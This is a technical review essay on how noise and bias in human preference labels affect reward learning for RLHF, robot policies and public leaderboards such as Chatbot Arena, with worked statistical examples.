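The 39% error rate for HH-RLHF is hard to reconcile with how often humans agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed about 72% of the time on items from this dataset when both made a choice, and the older agreement figure is 63%. Under the same assumption of independent errors, these imply error rates of 16% and 25%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 72% measures the students' agreement with each other rather than with the original labels.

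Pan and colleagues' data setup could explain much of the gap. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers won, but their method gives each answer its own label. Their 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, so the classifier was probably given each answer without the one it was compared with. A mediocre answer can correctly win against a bad one and correctly lose to a good one. If both answers in every pair come from the same range of quality, a quarter of correct labels go to winners of below-average quality or losers of above-average quality, and the output of even a perfect classifier given only one answer would not match those labels.

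Low ratios don't prove that labels are accurate either. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues used ratings of how severe the harm in an answer was. A classifier can probably predict these ratings from the text more easily than it can predict which of two helpful answers someone will like. If the people or models that supplied the labels consistently overrate long answers, the classifier learns to do the same and doesn't flag the errors.

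The noise ratios therefore measure disagreement with a classifier. Some of that disagreement comes from labeling errors, some from differences in taste, and some from correct labels that the classifier couldn't predict. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as only potentially noisy, and they report no human check. Asking several people to relabel a few hundred flagged answers, shown with the answers they were compared against and mixed with unflagged ones, would show how many flags are mistakes.

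## Experiments in which people give the comparisons

A scripted teacher makes only the errors that its programmer chose, so its labels can lead to different policies than people's labels do. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues measured the difference by running the same tasks with labels from contractors and with error-free labels calculated from the true reward.

On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. Randomly flipping 15% of labels would also halve the value of a label. On most Atari games, human labels gave similar or slightly worse results than the same number of error-free ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with each other, and labelled at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. The uneven pace would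 do harm even if every label were correct.

Human labels did better in two tasks. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, although the score counts only the cars passed. Some of these labels would count as errors against the true reward, but they helped because they rewarded the agent for progress before it could earn any points.

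### A few dozen answers per task

Few people will answer thousands of questions about one robot. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reduces the number of questions by first training a reward model on related tasks with known rewards, so that a person's answers only have to adjust it. On robot-arm tasks with error-free labels, this method generally needed a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE.

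They then asked one expert user to train policies on four simulated tasks, with 36 to 100 questions per policy. PEBBLE never learned to close a window from the expert's answers to 64 questions. It had also failed at this task with 200 error-free labels, so 64 answers would have been too few even without mistakes. PEBBLE did make progress on closing a door, probably because the arm can close it by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which may have hurt its performance on this task.

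The experiments with people also revealed a problem that doesn't appear with scripted teachers. Both methods select pairs of clips on which their reward models disagree, and those clips often look identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the user skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random. In the two robot-arm tasks, the expert skipped less and answered more accurately with the pre-trained method. Near the end of the window task, the expert compared a closed window with an open one when using that method, but two arm positions that were hard to tell apart when using PEBBLE. So the same person had different error rates with different algorithms, as did the simulated users of Akrour and colleagues.

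Four users, including the expert, also trained a two-jointed arm to reach a hidden target, answering 48 questions per policy. The pre-trained method beat PEBBLE for all four. Its performance declined only when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. At 75% accuracy, random errors would make 48 answers only as informative as 12 correct ones, which may still be enough when the reward model only has to locate a target.

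The 75% threshold is a rough estimate from four people, and the experiment did not control their accuracy. Poor learning could also have partly caused the low accuracy.

### Six questions, and the trouble with unfamiliar clips

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked only six questions per task. Their method keeps a probability distribution over feature weights. For each question, it draws several sets of weights, works out the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. It also redesigns the scene, for example by changing the surface of a road, to reveal differences that would not show in the original scene.

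Twenty-five people recruited at a university did two tasks. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across a table, and participants had instructions to keep it away from electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt, and participants knew that crossing grass might use more energy. Each person used CRED and two rival methods. One rival showed random trajectories in random scenes, and the other relied on its current best estimate of the weights, with some exploration.

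The table shows median results. The correlations are between the learned and true rewards. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose.

| Method | Coffee task: correlation | Delivery task: correlation | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories and scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Best guess with exploration | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage in correlation was statistically significant except against random trajectories in the coffee task, where a few participants had unusual results and may not have followed the instructions.

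Random trajectories performed about as well as CRED in simulations of the delivery task, but worse than CRED with people. These trajectories don't have to reach the destination, which makes them varied and informative for a simulated user that reads every feature exactly, but participants found them harder to interpret. A simulation can therefore rank two methods wrongly if it assumes that users judge strange trajectories as accurately as familiar ones.

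The correlations reflect more than human error. In the delivery task, the true reward subtracted 5 per unit of distance on asphalt, 2 per unit on grass and 1 per unit of path length, and these numbers can't be worked out from the instructions. Someone who avoided asphalt as told could weigh grass against distance differently and lower the correlation without making a mistake. The correlations also don't measure the selection loss, because an imperfect reward can still rank the best route first.

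A small study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much depends on how engineers use the comparisons. An expert compared pairs of spacecraft landings, and 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function by hand to match the expert's choices. All 11 could see how their weights scored each clip, and six also saw an overall score for agreement with the expert. Agents trained on these six practitioners' rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was significant (p = 0.04, one-sided), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

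Questions take far longer when people have to feel a policy instead of watching it. The wearer of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists movement, must try each setting before judging it. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compare each new setting with the one just before it, so each question needs only one new trial. They assume two minutes per question, so 200 questions still take 400 minutes.

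Park and Collins cite evidence that a wearer and an exoskeleton take about 330 minutes to adapt to each other, so a wearer who reverses an early choice when asked again may have adapted rather than made an error. They tested their method on simulated users who adapt in this way, not on real wearers.

### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

Careful answers can look like noise when an engineer wrongly assumes that people compare summed rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues develop their alternative, *regret*, which measures how far a clip's behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. In an environment without chance, it is

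$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}})$$

where R is the clip's summed reward and V is the total reward that the best policy would earn from a given position onwards.

Suppose a delivery van could earn a total reward of 40 from its starting position, with each move subtracting 1. In clip A, it makes three moves away from its destination, collects a coin worth 1, and ends where it could still earn 37. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and ends where it could earn 43. Clip A has the higher summed reward (−2 against −3), but its regret is 5 and clip B's is 0. With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts that they will choose B 99% of the time. If people follow the regret model, an engineer who assumes summed reward would count nearly all of their answers as mistakes.

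Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online. Participants learned the rewards of a delivery task, expressed as amounts of money, steered the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who hadn't understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

Regret predicted the labels better than summed reward did. On held-out labels, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. A model equally confident on every pair would have the first two losses if it were right 74% and 69% of the time. By this measure, switching from summed reward to regret lowers the apparent error rate from 31% to 26%, although people's answers are the same. Neither model explains the remaining apparent errors, which include close pairs and "no preference" answers as well as people's mistakes.

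The researchers also split the labels into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. In this task, using the wrong model of the judge mostly meant that more labels were needed.

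That result depended on which clips people compared. The researchers had added a second batch of pairs to help the summed-reward model, and without it this model led to policies worse than moving at random. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher summed reward, but it can change the best policy. If the van earns 1 per move instead of losing 1, its best policy is to drive around forever and never arrive. Even unlimited labels from a perfectly careful person can't correct this if the labels follow the summed-reward model.

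The regret model's better policies are weaker evidence about how people judge than its better predictions are. Knox and colleagues also generated artificial labels for 100 random delivery tasks. Each model learned from labels that fitted it exactly, and the regret model still did better. Part of its advantage therefore comes from how much regret-based labels reveal about a task, rather than from how accurately the model describes people. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

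### Changing how people answer

An engineer who has chosen a model of the judge can also try to make people follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised in 2026), tried three ways of doing this in the delivery task. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The control group usually saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by summed reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage judgements by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

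The table compares each group with its control group. "Closer" means the target model predicted the answers better. For the last column, the researchers judged from graphs how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies.

| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Effect on answers | Effect on learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
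| Values on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training in the same task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training in the same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training in another task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training in another task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No real difference | Better |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Closer, p < 0.05 | Better |
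| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly closer, not significant | Better |

Displaying the values is only a proof of concept, because an engineer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Changing the question requires no extra resources, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe its effect on the answers as relatively small. The p-values for the small groups are probably too low, because the tests compare individual answers and each person gave dozens of them. In a group of ten, one unusual participant can supply a tenth of the answers.

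More predictable answers don't always lead to better policies. The group trained to use summed reward gave answers that fitted the model better than the control group's, so an engineer would have estimated less noise, yet the learned policies were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that makes driving forever look attractive. When people trained to use regret in one task and answered in another, their answers fitted no better than the control group's, but the policies improved.

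People seem to find regret intuitive but hard to calculate. In the experiment with two tasks, the untrained control group followed the regret model more closely than the trained group followed summed reward. But people who had learned to calculate regret had more trouble staying focused and applying the model than those who had learned to add up rewards. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively instead of calculating it.

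Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, expecting them to consider where the van ended up. Their answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model. Wording can therefore change what people judge in ways its author didn't plan. An engineer who fits the intended model to such answers will treat the difference as noise.

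### A mixture that beat the best policy

Summed reward and regret both give each clip a single number. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues looked for preferences between driving policies that one number per policy can't explain. Fifty people compared five policies (A to E) for driving a simulated car, in all ten pairs. They preferred C to each of the others, and their preferences roughly ranked the remaining four.

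The participants also said which car in each pair was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. Bhatia and colleagues used these answers to find a mixture of policies that does acceptably on every criterion. The engineer defines a set of acceptable scores, for example that at least 40% of people prefer the mixture on comfort and at least 40% prefer it on speed. The *Blackwell winner* is the mixture whose scores stay closest to this set in its worst matchup against a rival. Estimating it to within an error of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to d²k/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of policies and k is the number of criteria.

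Two definitions of "acceptable" produced two mixtures of the original policies, and 41 new participants compared these mixtures with the original policies. Policy C beat the first mixture with 71% of the votes. The second mixture, which used policy E 65% of the time and C 31% of the time, beat C with 66% of the votes.

If a mixture just picks one of its parts at random, its chance of beating C should be the average of their chances, weighted by how often it picks each one. C ties with itself, and people preferred it to each of the other four, so that average is below 50%. A majority preferring the mixture to C contradicts this prediction.

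The evidence is fairly weak, however. The reported p-value of 0.03 is for only the mixture that won, and correcting for the two attempts raises it to 0.06. The result is also consistent with a single utility over *behaviour*. The system drew a new policy every 18 steps, and drives on two of the three roads lasted 80 steps, so participants watched a car that could change its style several times. They may have liked this changing behaviour better than C. In that case, a utility for each complete drive would fit their answers, but an engineer couldn't calculate the mixture's utility from the utilities of the policies in it.

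A cycle would be stronger evidence against a single utility, but Bhatia and colleagues don't report one. Suppose one passenger ranks three driving styles steady, cautious, brisk, another ranks them cautious, brisk, steady, and a third ranks them brisk, steady, cautious. Majorities of two to one then prefer steady to cautious, cautious to brisk, and brisk to steady. Nobody has made a mistake, and more answers from the same passengers will only confirm these majorities. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers on each pair gives all three styles the same utility, which wrongly suggests that the passengers are guessing.

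Random errors can also produce cycles, but these become rare with more data. For the passenger from the earlier examples, whose utilities are 3.2, 2.2 and 1.0, one answer per pair produces a cycle 11% of the time at β = 1. With 25 answers per pair, the majorities form a cycle less than once in 10,000 attempts. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles formed by single answers are equally likely to run in either direction, so a strong excess in one direction is a sign of a real cycle.

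Instead of buying more labels, an engineer who finds a real cycle can use a mixture of policies that no single policy beats on average (in this example, using each style a third of the time), give each passenger their own policy, or decide which criterion matters most.

### Matching human errors with simulated ones

None of these experiments compared human errors with simulated ones at the same rate, so we can't tell from them whether human errors do more harm. Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with perfect ones. In ANOLE's trial, the people made far fewer errors than the simulated teacher. Hejna and Sadigh measured how often each user agreed with the true reward, but didn't train policies with a scripted teacher of the same accuracy.

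Few studies deliberately vary the noise in human feedback. Ghosal and colleagues increased the noise in people's demonstrations but not in their comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed what people compared, and any effect on how carelessly people answered was incidental.

Researchers could test this directly by showing the same pairs to two groups, giving one unlimited time and the other two seconds per pair, and training policies on each group's labels. A scripted teacher could then provide a third set of labels with as many errors as the hurried group's, but on randomly chosen pairs. If the hurried group's labels led to better policies than the scripted ones, the group's errors probably fell mostly on close pairs. If they led to worse policies, the errors were probably biased in a consistent direction.

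## Public rankings of models and robot policies from human votes

Anyone choosing a chatbot can consult a public ranking built from other people's comparisons. Such rankings are an everyday form of policy selection, with far more judges than experiments have. Because the true utilities are unknown, researchers can't calculate the selection loss. They instead study how much the ranking changes when they remove or alter votes.

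The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website whose method its creators describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer, declares a tie, or rejects both. The site identifies the models only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform picks the two models and changes how often each one appears as models enter and leave the site. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) adds that the platform favours new models and pairs whose order is uncertain. By October 2024 the site had collected about two million votes.

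### From votes to scores and intervals

Suppose model A wins 520 of 1,000 votes against model B. The standard error of this 52% share is √(0.52 × 0.48/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 49% to 55%. The interval includes 50%, so the votes don't establish which model people prefer. A Bradley-Terry fit with β = 1 turns the share into a utility gap of 0.08, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.20. On the chess scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, A leads by 14 points, with an interval from −8 to 35. If the share stayed at 52%, the interval would exclude 50% after about 2,400 votes.

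Someone who has to choose now should still choose A. If both models were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is about a 90% chance that A is the preferred one. If B is better, the selection loss is probably small.

With many models, the fit estimates all the scores together, so votes against shared opponents count too. Suppose A and B are never compared directly, but each has 1,000 votes against model C, with A winning 60% and B 58%. The implied gap between A and B is again 0.08, but the interval now runs from −0.10 to 0.26. These 2,000 indirect votes give about as much precision as 480 direct ones, and the gap they imply is misleading if the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong.

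*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena calculates its intervals and ranks. The platform *bootstraps* the votes, which means it draws a new set at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. It does this many times, and the spread of a model's scores gives its interval. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

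This rule requires a larger gap to separate two models than a direct test does. If their scores have independent errors of equal size, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 2.8 standard errors of the difference, while a direct 95% test requires 1.96. But the intervals are too narrow because the bootstrap treats every vote as an independent draw. Huang and colleagues point out that the same or similar people may cast many of the votes.

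### Ties and robust intervals

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks six robot policies in a similar way. It rebuilds scenes from robot videos in a simulator, runs two policies from the same starting position, and shows both recordings to paid online workers. Each worker first had to judge ten pairs with an obvious winner and get at least eight right. A worker guessing at random would pass 5.5% of the time, so the quiz excludes most workers who guess, but it doesn't measure accuracy on close pairs. The workers made 8,749 comparisons, and before choosing they also had to describe what each robot did.

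Workers could declare a tie, but Jangir and colleagues leave ties out of the fit. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two policies each face the same opponent 100 times:

| Policy | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
| B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

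Policy A ranks first when ties are left out, because it rarely loses, but policy B ranks first when they are counted, because it wins far more often. Ties are evidence that two policies are close, so a fit that ignores them exaggerates the gap.

The usual interval for a Bradley-Terry score assumes that the model correctly predicts how much votes vary. Jangir and colleagues use a *sandwich* estimator, which measures the variation from the votes:

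$$V = H^{-1} S\, H^{-1}$$

H is the information the votes would contain if the model were right. S is the sum of the squared differences between each vote (1 or 0) and its predicted probability. If the model is right, S and H are about equal, so V is about equal to the usual H⁻¹. With only two policies, S and H are exactly equal.

The sandwich interval accounts for votes that vary more or less than the model predicts, but the score at its centre can still be wrong. Like the bootstrap, it treats each comparison as independent. Adding up the differences between each worker's votes and the model's predictions before squaring them would account for workers who repeat the same mistake.

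The workers ranked the six policies in the same order as an AI model that scored progress on each task. Both judged behaviour in the same simulator, so their agreement doesn't show that the order holds for real robots. Jangir and colleagues tested three of the policies on one task in the real world. Two succeeded both there and in simulation, and the third failed in both.

### Robot policies on tasks of unequal difficulty

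*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on policies run on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two of seven fixed policies without revealing their names. Evaluators arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies from closely matched starting positions. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred, and explained why. They made 612 comparisons, or about 29 for each pair of policies.

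Letting evaluators choose the tasks makes the test more varied, but the votes then no longer fit the plain Bradley-Terry model. When a task is trivial or impossible for both policies, the vote is close to 50/50. Suppose that on all other tasks, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 98.8%, as Bradley-Terry predicts. If half of all tasks are impossible for all three policies and votes on those tasks split evenly, the recorded rates are 70%, 70% and 74%. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two rates would predict 84% for the third.

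The order of the policies stays the same if every pair gets the same mix of tasks. Evaluators don't know which policies they are comparing, so the mix is the same on average, but with 29 comparisons per pair, some pairs will get more impossible tasks than others. A policy can also be good at one kind of task and poor at another, so its results depend on which tasks it gets.

Atreya and colleagues therefore extend the model. They assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden classes of task, and that policy A wins if it succeeds and B fails:

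$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(a_t)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(b_t)\bigr), \qquad a_t = \theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t$$

Here σ is the logistic function, ν_t is the share of tasks in class t, θ_A is policy A's overall ability, ψ_{A,t} is A's particular strength in that class, and τ_t is the difficulty of the class. The term b_t is defined the same way for policy B. As in RE-PO, the model is fitted with expectation-maximization, but here the algorithm estimates the class of each comparison.

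In this formula, the odds within a class that A alone succeeds, rather than B alone, are e to the power a_t − b_t. Difficulty, τ_t, cancels out, so it changes how often exactly one policy succeeds, but only the particular strengths can change the odds between the two. The formula also leaves out votes between two policies that both succeed or both fail, so the probabilities of A winning and B winning add up to less than 1.

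It's also hard to see how the votes could identify the classes. The fit doesn't use the task descriptions, so it can't distinguish two votes with the same policies and the same result. The data reduce to counts of wins, losses and ties for 21 pairs, while the default setting of 60 classes requires fitting more than 500 numbers. Penalties on large values constrain these numbers. If the extended model ranks policies better, that may be because its curve is more flexible rather than because it has identified the difficult tasks.

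To test the rankings, Atreya and colleagues built a reference ranking based on each policy's average progress score. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. Rankings from the votes agreed with the reference better than a conventional test with 17 standard tasks and 44 runs per policy. The extended model agreed better than plain Bradley-Terry, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

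The votes had an advantage over the conventional test because they came from the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as the reference. If the tasks happened to suit one policy, that policy ranked higher in both the votes and the reference. The comparison would be fairer if the votes came from half of the sessions and the reference from the other half.

The reference also measures something slightly different from preference. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores, often because the scores were equal. In one case, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight to the drawer while the other was distracted by plastic food. The evaluator had a good reason to prefer the more direct policy, although its progress score was no higher.

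### How few votes can change the top rank

Huang and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to confirm the change. The search can miss smaller sets, so the numbers below are upper limits. The last column shows how often the top model kept its place in 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of votes.

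| Ranking | Removals that change the top score | Removals that change who shares first place | Top model unchanged after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 29 | 77% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 125 | 100% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 160 | 100% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 25 | 100% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 92 | 100% |
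| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | | 100% |

The third column uses the ranks based on intervals, which usually take more removals to change. On Search Arena they take fewer, because another model can tie for first place without overtaking the leader.

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were preview versions of GPT-4. Both removed votes were losses by the second-ranked version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. As in PASTEL's update, each vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so such upsets have the most influence. For a loss that the model had only a 5% chance of suffering, the difference is 0.95.

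A rough calculation suggests the two versions must have been nearly tied. If the second-placed version had 5,000 votes, each adding an average of 0.2 to the information about its score, removing the two upsets would raise that score by 1.9/1,000, or 0.0019. If that is enough to overtake the leader, the fitted model predicted that people would prefer the leader in at most about 50.05% of direct comparisons, so it would have mattered very little which version was chosen.

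The basketball result also suggests that this sensitivity comes mainly from close contests. Careless voting can't explain why removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes the top team, because votes don't decide who wins a game. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also covers only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make its ranking more stable.

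### Which wrong rankings more votes would correct

If people prefer one of two models, enough votes will eventually show which one, but the number needed can be impractical. At a true preference of 50.05%, it would take about four million votes directly comparing the two models for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. It makes more sense to report a tie and choose on price or speed.

Careless votes mostly increase the number of votes needed for a reliable ranking. Zhao and colleagues replaced a share of about 55,000 real Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model fell from 36th to 41st place, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed 21st. They chose 10% for illustration and acknowledge that nobody knows the real share.

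The moves in opposite directions look like chance, since models in that part of the table have similar scores. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so the estimate here assumes that each had 1,800 votes. Randomising a tenth of those votes typically changes a model's win rate by about half a percentage point, while sampling error makes it uncertain by 1.2 points. A new set of careful votes could therefore move these models just as far. None of the three was near the top, so the test doesn't show how often careless votes change the winner.

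If 10% of votes are random, each vote provides about 81% as much information as a careful one, so a ranking needs about 1.2 times as many votes. Random votes also distort scores in a way that collecting more votes does not fix. If a model has a 95% chance of beating much weaker opponents, random votes lower its win rate to 91%, and a Bradley-Terry fit reduces its lead over them from 2.9 to 2.3 in log-odds. A model that plays only its equals still wins half the time, so its score is not lowered. Allowing for random votes in the fit would correct this distortion.

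Removing careless voters is difficult because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and separate ratings for qualities such as reasoning and style. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. To identify careless voters, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of models with other people's, because overall rankings should agree more than single votes do.

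Dishonest votes are more harmful than random ones because they all push the ranking in the same direction. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, an attacker who supplied 10% of the votes raised a model from 36th place to 29th. Collecting more honest votes would help only if the attacker didn't also add more votes.

Collecting more votes also does not remove a bias that voters share, such as a taste for long or polished answers. Suppose people who checked the facts would prefer B to A by 0.1 in utility, but A's longer answers add 0.2 to its apparent utility. A then wins 52.5% of votes. After 1,000 votes, the interval for A's win rate is 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, so the order is still uncertain. After 100,000 votes, it is 52.2% to 52.8%, and the wrong model ranks first with little statistical uncertainty.

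An analyst can add the difference in length between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry fit and estimate its effect separately from each model's score. This works only if each model's answers vary in length, since otherwise the effects of length and quality can't be separated. The adjustment can also overcorrect, since some long answers are better because they contain more information. The ranking still reflects the tastes of the site's visitors, who change from month to month.

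Selective entry can produce a wrong winner even if every vote is careful and unbiased. According to Huang and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that private testing on Chatbot Arena let large developers report only their best-performing versions. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, against opponents of the same strength. On average, luck alone raises the best-scoring version about 17 points above its true rating on the Elo scale used in chess. A model that beats its opponent 52% of the time leads by only 14 points.

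Ranking the chosen version only on votes collected after the developer chose it would remove this lucky lead, while adding those votes to the old ones would only dilute it. But if the versions really differ in length or style, the developer also uses private testing to find the one that best suits the voters' biases, and that version will keep its lead in fresh votes. Atreya and colleagues warn that robot rankings could face similar over-optimisation, though they think it less likely while robot policies still perform poorly.

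*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that some of Chatbot Arena's problems built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large providers. The organisers received the paper's recommendations before publication. If every tested version had to appear in the ranking, readers could see when a winner was the best of, say, ten attempts, and discount its lead.
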